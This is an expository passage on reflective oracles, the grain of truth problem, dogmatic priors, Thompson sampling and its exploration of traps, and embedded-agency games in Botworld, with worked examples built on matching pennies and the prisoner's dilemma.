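Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, extended the idea from single rounds to agents that learn and act over time. Leike and colleagues then used it in 2016 to give the first solution to the grain of truth problem for a large class. The construction needs a class of policies that contains both a mixture of all its members and the best responses to that mixture. With two actions, it works as follows:

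1. List every program that may consult the oracle, and let the oracle complete its probabilities. Each program now defines a policy, even if it sometimes fails to print a move. The class of these policies includes every computable policy. Without completion there would be no usable list, because no program can tell in general which programs always print a move.
2. Give each policy a positive prior weight. With the oracle, a program can calculate the mixture's probability for the next move to any accuracy, and it can then make that move with that probability. The mixture is therefore a policy in the class.
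3. Combine the rules of a computable game with the mixture, which stands for the unknown opponent. The result is agent 1's model of its environment, and its probabilities are again calculable to any accuracy with the oracle.
4. Calculate the value of each action by considering every plan for the next $m$ rounds. Later rounds can change the value by no more than their share of the discount weight, which shrinks to zero as $m$ grows.
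5. Ask the oracle about the comparison program for these two values, and play the answer.

The last step settles ties, which calculation alone cannot do. It takes one oracle query, and if the values are equal, either answer is a best response. The resulting policy is a program that queries the oracle, so it is already on the list.

Step 2 is harder for the Solomonoff prior because its weights add up to less than 1 and a program can only approximate it from below. Wyeth and colleagues use a program that queries the oracle about its own earlier forecasts and divides by them to scale up its probabilities. The program queries the oracle only about shorter histories, so the definition isn't circular.

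When AIXI's hypotheses were given a halting oracle, the agent itself needed something stronger. With a reflective oracle, the agent needs only the oracle its hypotheses already have, but its policy may have to randomise. A deterministic best response always exists, but Leike and colleagues note that it typically lies outside the class.

The evader is now one of the agent's hypotheses, so dominance limits how often it can exploit the agent. Suppose agent 1 knows the rules of matching pennies, cares only about the current round and predicts agent 2 with the mixture. In each round, agent 2 asks the oracle which side agent 1 is more likely to show and shows the other. Let agent 2's policy have prior weight $2^{-30}$. Whenever agent 1 is more likely to show one side, agent 2 is certain to show the other, to which agent 1's forecast gave a probability of at most 1/2. In each of these rounds, the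 mixture loses at least 1 bit more than a forecaster who knew agent 2's program would, and dominance limits the expected total of these extra losses to 30 bits. The expected number of these rounds is therefore at most 30, even in an infinite game. In all the others, agent 1 shows heads with a probability of exactly 1/2 and wins half the time. Without the oracle, its forecasts only approached 1/2, and the evader won every round.

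### Why a reflective oracle exists

The right answer to each query may depend on the answers to many others, so it is not obvious that one oracle can answer them all consistently. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one can. An infinite table can list the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each query. The table determines what the programs print, and therefore which answers are correct. If the table's own answers are correct for those programs, it is a reflective oracle. In the example of the program that does the opposite, the table has one entry, $r$, and 1/2 is its only consistent value. Ky Fan's extension of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions guarantees that the full table has a consistent solution too.

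This proof does not show how to find the table. For a finite list of queries that refer only to one another, Fallenstein and colleagues build a game whose Nash equilibria give the answers. For the single query above, the game has three players. The first player's probability of choosing 1 is the oracle's answer, and the second player has to copy that probability because it plays a variant of matching pennies against the third.

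Leike and colleagues found a search that approximates a complete oracle. They number all the queries, and at stage $k$ the search fills in a table of probabilities for the first $k$ queries, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It then runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps and rejects the table if their output so far already contradicts an entry. If the table passes, the search moves on to stage $k + 1$, where it adds one query and adjusts the old entries slightly. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries another table.

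The search never runs out of tables, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded values pass every test. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search can return to any stage only finitely often, and every entry converges. The limit is a reflective oracle, which is therefore limit-computable. But there is no way to tell when the search has returned to an early stage for the last time, so one can never be sure that an entry is nearly right.

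A reflective oracle reveals what programs print, but Leike and colleagues prove that no method of using it to decide whether programs halt works with every reflective oracle. Suppose one did. A program could then use the limit-computable oracle to decide halting questions, and use those decisions to calculate that oracle's probabilities to within 1/3. It could calculate the probability that the oracle answers 1 to a query about the program itself, then print whatever made the answer wrong. Because the program tosses no coins, the oracle would have to answer with certainty, and its answer would be false.

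The restriction to methods that work with every reflective oracle is necessary. Wyeth and colleagues point out that if a program never prints anything, the oracle may complete it in any way. Some reflective oracles could therefore contain a full list of which programs halt, though these oracles are not limit-computable.

### Learning to toss a coin

Leike and colleagues built a class of environments and wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies immediately to Bayesian agents with a prior over that class. They concluded that, in any repeated game, each agent's policy almost surely becomes an ε-best response and remains one, provided the agents know the game and know that all the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues correct this in a manuscript dated September 2024 that appeared online in August 2025. The earlier paper didn't build the class of policies that the theorem needs or prove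 that the theorem's conditions hold. The agents also don't need to know that the others are Bayesian. And Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion is about the path of play, which is weaker than a conclusion about the players' actual policies.

The 2025 version gives the proof. Each player models each opponent separately with the mixture over the class and plays the best response that the oracle selects. Every player's policy is then in the class, so the mixture gives it positive weight and absolute continuity holds. If the game meets Kalai and Lehrer's other conditions, play therefore approaches that of an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε > 0. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes.

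Wyeth and colleagues' example is matching pennies. For players who discount the future heavily, they conclude that both eventually show heads and tails with nearly equal probability. Patience weakens what a given ε guarantees. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, neither player can expect more than 1/2 + ε, because the other can always toss coins. If agent 2 shows heads with probability 1/2 + δ in the current round, agent 1 can show heads once and then toss coins, for a value of $1/2 + (1 - \gamma)\,\delta$. Agent 1's policy must come within ε of this, so

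$$\delta \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1 - \gamma}$$

With ε = 0.01, the lean is at most about 0.02 for a player who cares only about the current round, and at most about 0.2 for a player with $\gamma = 0.9$. Since the theorem holds for every ε, even patient players eventually choose their moves with probabilities arbitrarily close to 50/50.

This is a stronger result than the long-run averages of fictitious play, in which both players' moves stayed deterministic. A Bayesian agent randomises only if its two actions have exactly equal values, so this result requires exact ties to become typical. The oracle can produce these ties because it fills in moves for the programs in the mixture that never print one. Suppose the other programs contribute 0.30 to the forecast for heads and 0.45 to the forecast for tails, leaving 0.25 for programs that print nothing. The oracle can then set the forecast for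 heads anywhere between 0.30 and 0.55, including exactly 1/2.

The 2025 paper also extends the proofs to any finite number of actions, which requires a stricter definition of the oracle. With three actions, an oracle that treated each one separately could assign a probability of 1/2 to each of rock, paper and scissors for a program that never prints anything. Wyeth and colleagues require the completed probabilities to add up to 1 and show that such an oracle exists and can be limit-computable. They also apply the construction to agents that predict their own actions. A LessWrong post announcing the paper, *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth*, said it was a journal version of the 2016 work but had not yet been published in a journal.

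All of this assumes that the players know the rules. Leike and colleagues had already shown that when players don't know the rules, Bayesian agents can fail to reach equilibrium in matching pennies even with a grain of truth, while agents that use Thompson sampling do reach it.

### How the class avoids the impossibility theorems

The class has three of the four properties that Nachbar proved incompatible. Players learn to predict any opponent in it, because the mixture dominates every member. The class also contains the best responses, and it contains the simple variants of each policy, since a program can flip another program's moves. It lacks the fourth property, purity, because some randomising policies in it have no deterministic version that avoids their unlikely actions.

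Wyeth and colleagues prove this with a policy that differs from every deterministic one. In round $t$, it queries the oracle on whether the $t$-th program on the list is more likely to show heads than tails after the current history, and then shows the opposite side. If that program is deterministic, the oracle's answer is certain, so the policy always makes a different move in that round. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each one at some point makes a move to which this policy gives probability 0. The policy is also on the list, and when it reaches its own number, it queries the oracle about itself and does the opposite, so it shows heads or tails with probability 1/2 each.

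Without purity, Nachbar's argument has no deterministic policy $s$ to start from. If a policy tosses a fair coin, its evil twin also tosses a fair coin, which does not harm the original policy.

Foster and Young's theorem and Wyeth and colleagues' convergence result cover different games. The first requires rewards shifted by a continuous random draw, and its conclusion holds for almost every shifted game. Programs can compute only countably many shifts, so the draw almost surely gives one that no program can compute. Wyeth and colleagues' result holds for every computable game, including the snack game with the rewards in the earlier example, where the oracle has enough freedom to produce the exact forecast that leaves agent 1 indifferent.

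Excluding games with uncomputable payoffs matters, even though any payoffs that someone can write down exactly are computable, because convergence depends on exact ties. If the world added to an agent's reward for heads a tiny amount that no program could compute even with the oracle, the ties would disappear and Foster and Young's argument would apply again.

### One oracle for all players

The players must all consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real players. They suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. It is also natural for an agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment.

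Agents that use different oracles can fail to coordinate. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Agent 1's oracle makes both players choose A, and agent 2's makes both choose B. Agent 1 then plays A, expecting agent 2 to do the same, while agent 2 plays B, expecting the same of agent 1, so both earn 0. Using different oracles would do no harm in a single round of matching pennies, because the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/2, and every reflective oracle produces it.

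In a repeated game the players might notice the mismatch and adapt, but the convergence theorem no longer applies. An agent whose oracle differs from agent 1's may follow a policy that no program can compute with agent 1's oracle, and agent 1's prior then gives that policy no weight. No single oracle covers every policy. Every computable policy is in the class whichever oracle agent 1 uses, so the shared oracle matters mainly for opponents as capable as the agent, which the construction was supposed to add.

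So part of the agreement between the players comes from the oracle. They still have to learn which programs their opponents run, but the oracle fixes in advance how every program that queries it about other programs will behave, and it supplies the exact forecasts that produce ties. Sharing the oracle makes the players' beliefs compatible, whereas Kalai and Lehrer had to assume compatible beliefs from the start.

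### What limit-computability allows

With the right oracle, all the policies in the class are limit-computable. Leike and Hutter obtained a limit-computable version of AIXI only by accepting a loss of up to ε. The new agents' best responses are exact, because letting the oracle randomise removes the difficulty with ties.

An approximation that converges eventually is still far from a program that can play. Leike and colleagues suggest that practical methods could follow from their result, but neither they nor Wyeth and colleagues say how long the search must run before its answers are reasonably accurate. Ten queries with entries rounded to multiples of 1/1024 already give more than $10^{30}$ possible tables, though the search need not visit them all. A query about a long history may also come very late in the numbering.

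A real agent would have to stop the search and move. It could still choose at random using the probabilities the search had reached, but it couldn't tell how far off they were. The truncated search is an ordinary program, so an opponent with slightly more computing time could run it, see which side the agent favoured and show the other.

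## Matching pennies with priors that forbid exploration, and the repair by random sampling

Two Bayesian agents that share a reflective oracle and know the rules of matching pennies end up showing each side about half the time. If they don't know the rules, they can repeat a lopsided pattern forever, even though each agent's prior gives positive weight to what the other does. The cause is a dogmatic prior, which Leike and Hutter constructed and named in 2015. An agent with this prior expects zero reward from then on if it departs from one particular policy, so it never finds out what other policies would earn.

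### A prior that enforces a policy

Take any computable policy $\pi$ and any universal mixture $\xi$. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$ for as long as the agent does what $\pi$ prescribes. After the agent's first departure from $\pi$, $\nu$ pays 0 for ever. They then mix the two, using a small positive number ε:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

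The new mixture is still universal, because it contains $\xi$ and therefore gives positive weight to every environment that $\xi$ covers. The two weights add up to less than 1, but Bayes' rule divides by their total. If the agent has followed $\pi$ throughout the history $h$, then $\nu(h) = \xi(h)$, and the posterior weight of $\nu$ is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu(h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

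This number does not depend on $h$. With ε = 0.1, the agent gives $\nu$ a weight of 10/11 both before round one and after a million rounds of obedience. The weight can't change, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same forecasts for an obedient agent.

Now compare the agent's options. If it keeps following $\pi$, both parts of the mixture promise the same value, $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$. If it departs, $\nu$ pays nothing and $\xi$ pays at most 1, so departing is worth at most

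$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \cdot 1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.1 that is about 0.091. The theorem follows: whenever $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) > \varepsilon$, the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the agent's only optimal action. The agent therefore keeps following $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than 0.1 a round, even if another policy would earn 1 every round. It may deviate only when that expectation is 0.1 or less.

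Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. If the policy $\pi$ gets every third bit right, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent at an average reward of 1/3 per bit, although guessing by coin toss would earn an average of 1/2.

### Two dogmatic agents

In their paper on the grain of truth problem, Leike and colleagues let two such agents play matching pennies. Each agent observes only its own reward, and neither knows what game it is playing or that there is another player. Agent 1, who wins if the sides match, has a prior that is dogmatic about repeating heads, heads, tails. Agent 2's prior is dogmatic about always showing heads. The play repeats every three rounds, and the last two columns give the value of continuing from each round at $\gamma = 0.9$.

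| Round of the cycle | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Reward of agent 1 | Reward of agent 2 | Value for agent 1 | Value for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | heads | heads | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | tails | heads | 0 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

Agent 1 earns an average of 2/3 per round and agent 2 earns 1/3. Either could earn 1 in every round against the other's sequence, agent 1 by always showing heads and agent 2 by repeating tails, tails, heads.

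The theorem applies only if both agents always expect more than ε from their own sequences. On-policy value convergence implies that their forecasts approach the values in the table, so from some round on, agent 1 expects more than 0.6 and agent 2 more than 0.29. In the finitely many rounds before that, the expected values are above zero because $\xi$ includes environments that always give reward 1. So some positive ε is below all these values, and if both priors use it, the agents repeat the pattern forever.

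Agent 2 always earns at least 0.63 less than it could, so play never reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε below 0.63. This figure assumes that agent 1 would stick to its sequence if agent 2 changed its play. But agent 1 would then lose every round, and once its expected reward fell far enough, its prior would no longer keep it on that sequence. The smaller the ε in agent 1's prior, the more losses this takes, so if that ε is small enough, agent 2 could collect most of the discounted gain before agent 1 reacted.

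Both priors cover every environment that a program with the oracle can produce, so each agent has a grain of truth. Each agent also comes to forecast its own rewards almost perfectly, so the prediction claim holds. The earnings claim fails for both agents, and the equilibrium claim fails with it.

An opponent that knew agent 1's prior could do even better. Suppose ε is 0.1 and agent 1's forecasts have settled. Agent 2 could win five rounds out of every six and let agent 1 win the sixth. At $\gamma = 0.9$, agent 1's value would then never fall below about 0.126, so agent 1 would keep repeating heads, heads, tails.

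### What the agents would gain from knowing the rules

An agent that knows the rules of matching pennies gives $\nu$ no weight, as with the zero environment earlier, but it might still believe, for example, that leaving its sequence will make the opponent start to outguess it. But tossing a fair coin earns 1/2 on average against any opponent, so leaving is worth at least 1/2 from the next round on.

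That is enough to make agent 2 leave the pattern, since it expects only about 1/3 from always showing heads. Agent 1 might keep following the pattern, because continuing is worth 0.63 to it in the third round of the cycle. Switching to heads would win that round, but if agent 1 then earned only 1/2 a round, its value would be $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. Once agent 2 changes its play, though, the pattern ends, as it must if play is to approach an equilibrium.

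Knowing the rules may help less in other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself only 1/4 a round, well below the 3/4 from lasting cooperation. This is why, in the earlier example, a player who knew the rules could still defect forever against a forgiving opponent.

### Whether such priors are contrived

One objection is that nobody would choose a prior that puts ten elevenths of its weight on a bizarre threat. Leike and Hutter agree that the universal Turing machine behind this prior should be regarded as unnatural, but nobody has supplied a criterion for deciding which machines are natural.

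One candidate is to require that the machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. The dogmatic machine does quite well on this test. It can run any program written for the standard machine with about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, or ten bits if ε is 0.001. The program that lets the standard machine simulate the dogmatic one consists mainly of a description of the standard machine, $\pi$ and ε, which is short for a policy as simple as heads, heads, tails. The test also doesn't specify which machine should be the standard. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard by ranking all universal machines according to how easily they simulate each other. He was looking for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists.

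The theorem therefore refutes the claim that any universal prior is good enough. It leaves open whether a sensible one would behave well. A designer can still reject dogmatic priors case by case, but that requires judgment about particular environments, which the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

The freedom to choose the universal machine also affects attempts to measure intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed scoring a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if its prior and the measure use the same machine. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different machine. They also show that a policy that does nothing scores close to the maximum when the measure uses a suitably chosen machine.

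They also construct a prior under which an agent that cares about only the first $m$ rounds has no preferences. Every program on the new machine begins with $m$ arbitrary bits, which the machine uses to scramble the agent's actions before running the rest of the program. Averaged over all programs, the first $m$ percepts don't depend on the actions, so every policy is optimal. This machine is easier to dismiss, since it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer and has to change with the agent's lifetime.

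### Agents that stop exploring by themselves

A universal-prior agent can explore too little even if nobody chose its prior to prevent exploration. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 and 2013, before Leike and Hutter described the dogmatic prior, that AIXI fails to learn to act optimally in some computable environments. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal, which would require the gap between its expected future earnings and the best achievable to shrink to zero in every environment in the class.

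Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate the problem with a small class of environments. A safe action always pays 1/2. A risky action pays 0 before step $i$ and 1 from step $i$ on, but the agent doesn't know $i$. Its prior gives weight 1/2 to the hypothesis that the risky action never pays, and weight

$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

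to each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

At step 0, the risky action has a 1/4 chance of already yielding the higher reward. Trying it once, and returning to the safe action if it fails, has an expected value of $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$. This is more than the 0.5 from never trying it, so the agent explores at least once.

Suppose the agent also tries at step 100 and gets 0. That rules out every starting step up to 100, and the hypothesis that the risky action never pays now has weight 102/103. However long the agent waits, another attempt is worth at most

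$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455$$

which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. By the same calculation, a failed attempt at step 9 is already enough to end exploration.

Stopping is sensible if the risky action never yields a reward. But the agent behaves the same way if the action starts to yield rewards after the agent's last attempt. From then on it earns 1/2 a round when it could earn 1, so its value stays 1/2 below the optimum forever. No action in this example does lasting harm, and the prior is open-minded by ordinary standards. The agent stops because each failure lowers the probability it assigns to success, and because the discounted value of the future is bounded.

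### Drawing a hypothesis at random

Thompson sampling gets round this by making the agent act on hypotheses that it considers unlikely. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, apply a version of it to any countable class of environments. The agent repeats two steps:

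1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities given by the current posterior weights.
2. Follow a policy that is optimal in that environment until only a small fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the discount weight is left, and then draw again.

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a stretch lasts 22 rounds if $\varepsilon_t$ is 0.1 and 44 rounds if it is 0.01. The stretches get longer over time because $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks towards zero. The agent commits to a whole stretch because some policies bring reward only if it follows them for many steps in a row.

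The earlier agent, which earned 0.6 from action A, never tried action B because it gave B only a 1/10 chance of yielding 1. A Thompson sampler with the same beliefs draws the hypothesis that B yields 1 about once in ten draws, and then plays B. The chance that it still hasn't tried B after 44 draws is below 1%. If B yields 0, the sampler may earn nothing until its next draw.

A dogmatic prior can't keep a Thompson sampler following $\pi$ forever either. With ε = 0.1, the sampler draws $\nu$ with probability 10/11 and follows $\pi$. Otherwise it draws an ordinary hypothesis, which may recommend a different action. The posterior odds don't change while the agent follows $\pi$, so the chance of drawing an ordinary hypothesis never shrinks. Suppose that agent 1, facing an opponent who always shows heads, draws the hypothesis that heads always wins. In the third round of the cycle it shows heads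 and gets a reward of 1. Since $\nu$ gave that reward probability 0, the posterior weight of $\nu$ drops to 0 for good.

Leike and colleagues prove that this works in general. If the true environment $\mu$ is in the class, the sampler's policy $\pi_T$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}_{\mu}(h) - V^{\pi_T}_{\mu}(h)\right] \to 0$$

as the history $h$ gets longer. They call this asymptotic optimality in mean. The proof runs roughly as follows.

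1. With probability 1, the posterior weight of $\mu$ does not shrink to zero.
2. The hypotheses that keep their weight come to agree about the percepts that the sampler's own behaviour will produce. This is the usual on-policy learning.
3. The sampler's behaviour includes the best policy for every hypothesis $\rho$ that keeps its weight, because there is a lasting chance of drawing $\rho$ twice in a row. The surviving hypotheses must therefore also nearly agree about what each of these policies would earn.
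4. Suppose that the sampler draws $\rho$. Write $\pi^{*}_{\mu}$ and $\pi^{*}_{\rho}$ for the policies that are optimal in $\mu$ and in $\rho$. Then

$$V^{\pi^{*}_{\mu}}_{\mu} \approx V^{\pi^{*}_{\mu}}_{\rho} \le V^{\pi^{*}_{\rho}}_{\rho} \approx V^{\pi^{*}_{\rho}}_{\mu}$$

so the policy that the sampler follows is nearly as good in the true environment as the best one.

The argument fails at step 3 for a Bayesian agent, which follows a single policy that is best on average. This policy need not include the actions that would be best if one of the agent's less likely hypotheses were true.

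The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and exploration can lose a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues describe a choice between $n + 1$ options in which the first always gives a reward slightly below 1, one unknown option gives exactly 1, and all the others give 0. A Bayesian agent that is impatient enough takes the first option forever. A Thompson sampler tries about $n/2$ of the others before it finds the best one. If $n$ is 1000 and the first option gives 0.99, the Bayesian agent loses about 10 units of reward over the first thousand rounds, while the sampler loses about 500.

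### Convergence when nobody knows the game

The theorem applies to each player in a game if the class contains that player's subjective environment. With a reflective oracle, the class does contain it, because a program with the oracle can carry out Thompson sampling over the class and can also simulate the game's rules combined with several players who use it. The class therefore meets the stronger grain-of-truth condition that Wyeth and colleagues set for unknown games.

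Leike and colleagues conclude that in any computable game where all players use Thompson sampling over this class, the probability that a given player's policy is an ε-best response approaches 1 for any ε above zero. The players don't need to know the rules or how many opponents they have.

This result is stronger in one respect than Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which describes only the path of play, because the actual policies become ε-best responses to one another. In the earlier example of two players who always defect, player 1 gave a weight of 0.01 to the hypothesis that its opponent would return its cooperation. A Thompson sampler would draw that hypothesis about once in a hundred draws, try cooperating, and raise its own value from 0.25 to 0.675. In matching pennies, two samplers who don't know the rules come to choose each side with nearly equal probability.

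In another respect the conclusion is weaker than Kalai and Lehrer's. Their players stay near equilibrium from some round on, but a sampler may make bad moves infinitely often as long as they become rare. Leike and colleagues give an example in which it does. The sampler draws a hypothesis under which taking two detours in a row earns a reward. After the first detour the best move is to turn back, but the sampler is committed to the second. At $\gamma = 0.9$ each such mistake lowers the value by at least 0.045, and with probability 1 the sampler makes it infinitely often.

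Avoiding such relapses takes a different method of exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe an agent named Inq whose value converges to the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment, provided it does not become more and more farsighted. No deterministic policy can achieve this. Inq considers expeditions of every length, chosen to teach it as much as possible about its environment. The more it expects to learn from one, the more likely it is to take the expedition's next step. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of exploring falls to zero, though Inq never commits to stopping.

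### An opponent that never forgives

Suppose a Thompson sampler plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma against the grim trigger, the policy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. The payoffs are the same as before, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The sampler knows the rules and has only two hypotheses about its opponent. It gives a weight of 0.9 to the grim trigger, which is the truth, and 0.1 to an opponent who always cooperates.

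While both players cooperate, the two hypotheses give the same predictions, so their weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1. In about one draw in ten, the sampler picks the unconditional cooperator. The best policy against that opponent is to defect every time, which earns 1 a round, so the sampler defects and the grim trigger never cooperates again. The best attainable reward then falls from 3/4 to 1/4 a round.

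If each stretch lasts 22 rounds, the sampler cooperates for 198 rounds on average before its first defection. Over a million rounds it earns about 250,000, whereas cooperating throughout would have earned 750,000. It still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could earn more after the defection.

A Bayesian agent with the same prior never defects. It expects 0.75 from cooperating for ever and only $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.325 = 0.3925$ from defecting and then adapting. If the opponent turns out to be an unconditional cooperator, the Bayesian agent is the one that does worse:

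| Opponent | Bayesian agent, long-run reward per round | Thompson sampler, long-run reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Cooperates whatever happens | 3/4 | 1 |

No agent can get the better entry in both rows. The two opponents behave identically until the first defection, so an agent that never provokes the grim trigger never discovers that it could exploit the other opponent. Its value against the unconditional cooperator would stay 1/4 below the best, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. Therefore, if an agent's class contains both opponents, as a universal class does, and the agent is asymptotically optimal, it will eventually set off the grim trigger with probability 1. Even if an agent with a universal prior puts nearly all its weight on the true opponent, sampling will eventually make it defect.

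Leike and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, writing that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps and even forces it to explore them all "because they might contain hidden treasure." They also prove that the sampler's regret per round goes to zero if its mistakes are recoverable, a condition the grim trigger violates.

### Why an optimal explorer tries everything

Cohen and colleagues generalise the point from one opponent to almost any danger. They prove that if an agent's value converges to the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment, and its value in the true environment does not approach the maximum of 1, then any event it remains able to bring about eventually happens. The second condition holds against the grim trigger, where no policy is worth more than 3/4.

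An event remains within reach if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring and a fixed computable plan of fixed length, started in that situation, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Setting off the grim trigger meets this definition because the situation arises in every round before the first defection, the plan is a single move, and the probability is 1.

The proof depends on a lemma called "Try Everything". Suppose an agent carries out some plan four times and then never again. Another environment could be identical to the true one until the plan's fifth completion, then pay the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable if the true one is, and it agrees with everything the agent ever sees. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well there too, so it must complete the plan a fifth time. By the same argument, it must complete the plan a sixth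 time, and so on without end. If each attempt carries a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about 0.00004.

The paper's title comes from applying the theorem to the agent's own destruction. Either the agent eventually destroys itself, or it reaches a state from which it no longer could, which the paper treats as a severe loss of ability. The paper also proves a slightly weaker version for agents whose average shortfall over time goes to zero. It counts the Thompson sampler among these agents, although Leike and colleagues had left open whether it belongs there. The answer doesn't affect the grim trigger case, because optimality in mean already forces the defection.

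Cohen and colleagues report that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump. They therefore consider it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring at some point. Orseau had shown this to be a failure of AIXI, but it also keeps AIXI from trying every possible mistake.

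They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, but when it expects to learn enough from watching the mentor, it may let the mentor choose. In the limit it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

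Against the grim trigger, a mentor that never defects would keep Mentee's exploration harmless, but Mentee's own choices would still depend on its beliefs. With the two hypotheses above, defecting would have the higher expected reward if Mentee gave the unconditional cooperator a weight of more than about 0.63, so Mentee would defect even when it was not exploring.

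## Games that turn on the agent's own code or on its copies

The results so far assume a dualistic model, in which nothing in the world can read or change the program that chooses the agent's actions. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares such an agent to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. If the agent's hardware is part of the world, other players could inspect the agent's code, measure the hardware's temperature or run a second copy of the agent.

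The evading opponent used the agent's decision rule only to predict the agent's next action. In this section's games, an opponent may respond to the code itself, so that two programs with identical outputs get different rewards. Or the opponent may run the same code as the agent, so that the agent's choice is strong evidence of what the opponent will do.

### A trade that requires the agent to rewrite its code

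In 2014 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a game set in Botworld, a simulated grid world that includes the robots' own programs. The game has two squares and two robots. Rob, the player, starts on the left square with cargo worth \$1. Omega starts on the right with cargo worth \$100 and has shields, so Rob can't take the cargo by force. Rob's score is the total value of what the robots on the left square are carrying after five steps.

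Omega will swap cargoes if it can be sure that Rob will hand over the \$1. Rob's program may be far too large to simulate, so Omega uses a cruder test. It looks at the first eight registers of Rob's memory and checks that they contain a short program of a fixed form, which will drop the cargo on the next step and do nothing else. This test turns away some honest traders, but nobody can cheat it. The winning sequence is:

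| Step | Rob | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves to the right square | waits |
| 2 | overwrites its first eight registers with the required program | waits |
| 3 | drops the \$1 cargo, as the new program dictates | drops the \$100 cargo if Rob has passed the test |
| 4 | picks up the \$100 cargo | can pick up the \$1 cargo |
| 5 | returns to the left square | |

After the trade, the last of the eight registers may start any other program, so Rob can go back to code it stored elsewhere in its memory.

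Soares wrote a short fixed program that wins the \$100, though he doesn't consider it intelligent. He wanted to know whether a general learner could discover what Omega requires, so he imagined running AIXI-tl, the time-bounded version of AIXI, on Rob's hardware and repeating the five steps many times without resetting Rob's registers.

AIXI-tl never gets the \$100, however large it is and however long it trains. It controls only the output register, which sends commands such as "move right" or "drop". The registers that Omega inspects contain AIXI-tl's own code, and no output can replace that code. Full AIXI, in a version of Botworld powerful enough to run it, would fail for the same reason.

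The game is a counterexample to the claim that AIXI-tl does at least as well as any other program with the same limits on running time and length, because a much smaller program beats it when the program itself is part of the game. It doesn't refute the earnings claim, because value is defined for policies, and a policy specifies only outputs. As long as AIXI's code is in Rob's registers, Omega never trades, so no sequence of outputs can earn more than \$1. If AIXI sent the same five commands as the winning program, it would give away its \$1 and get nothing in return.

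### An opponent that measures waste heat

Soares's second game doesn't require anyone to read code. Rob's reward comes first in each cell:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Rob exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rob can exploit Omega only after a long computation, which warms Rob's hardware. Omega measures Rob's temperature and defects whenever it rises. An agent that knew this would avoid heavy computation, cooperate and earn 2. AIXI-tl runs through an enormous number of programs before every move, even when it is going to cooperate, so its hardware is always hot, Omega defects, and it earns 1.

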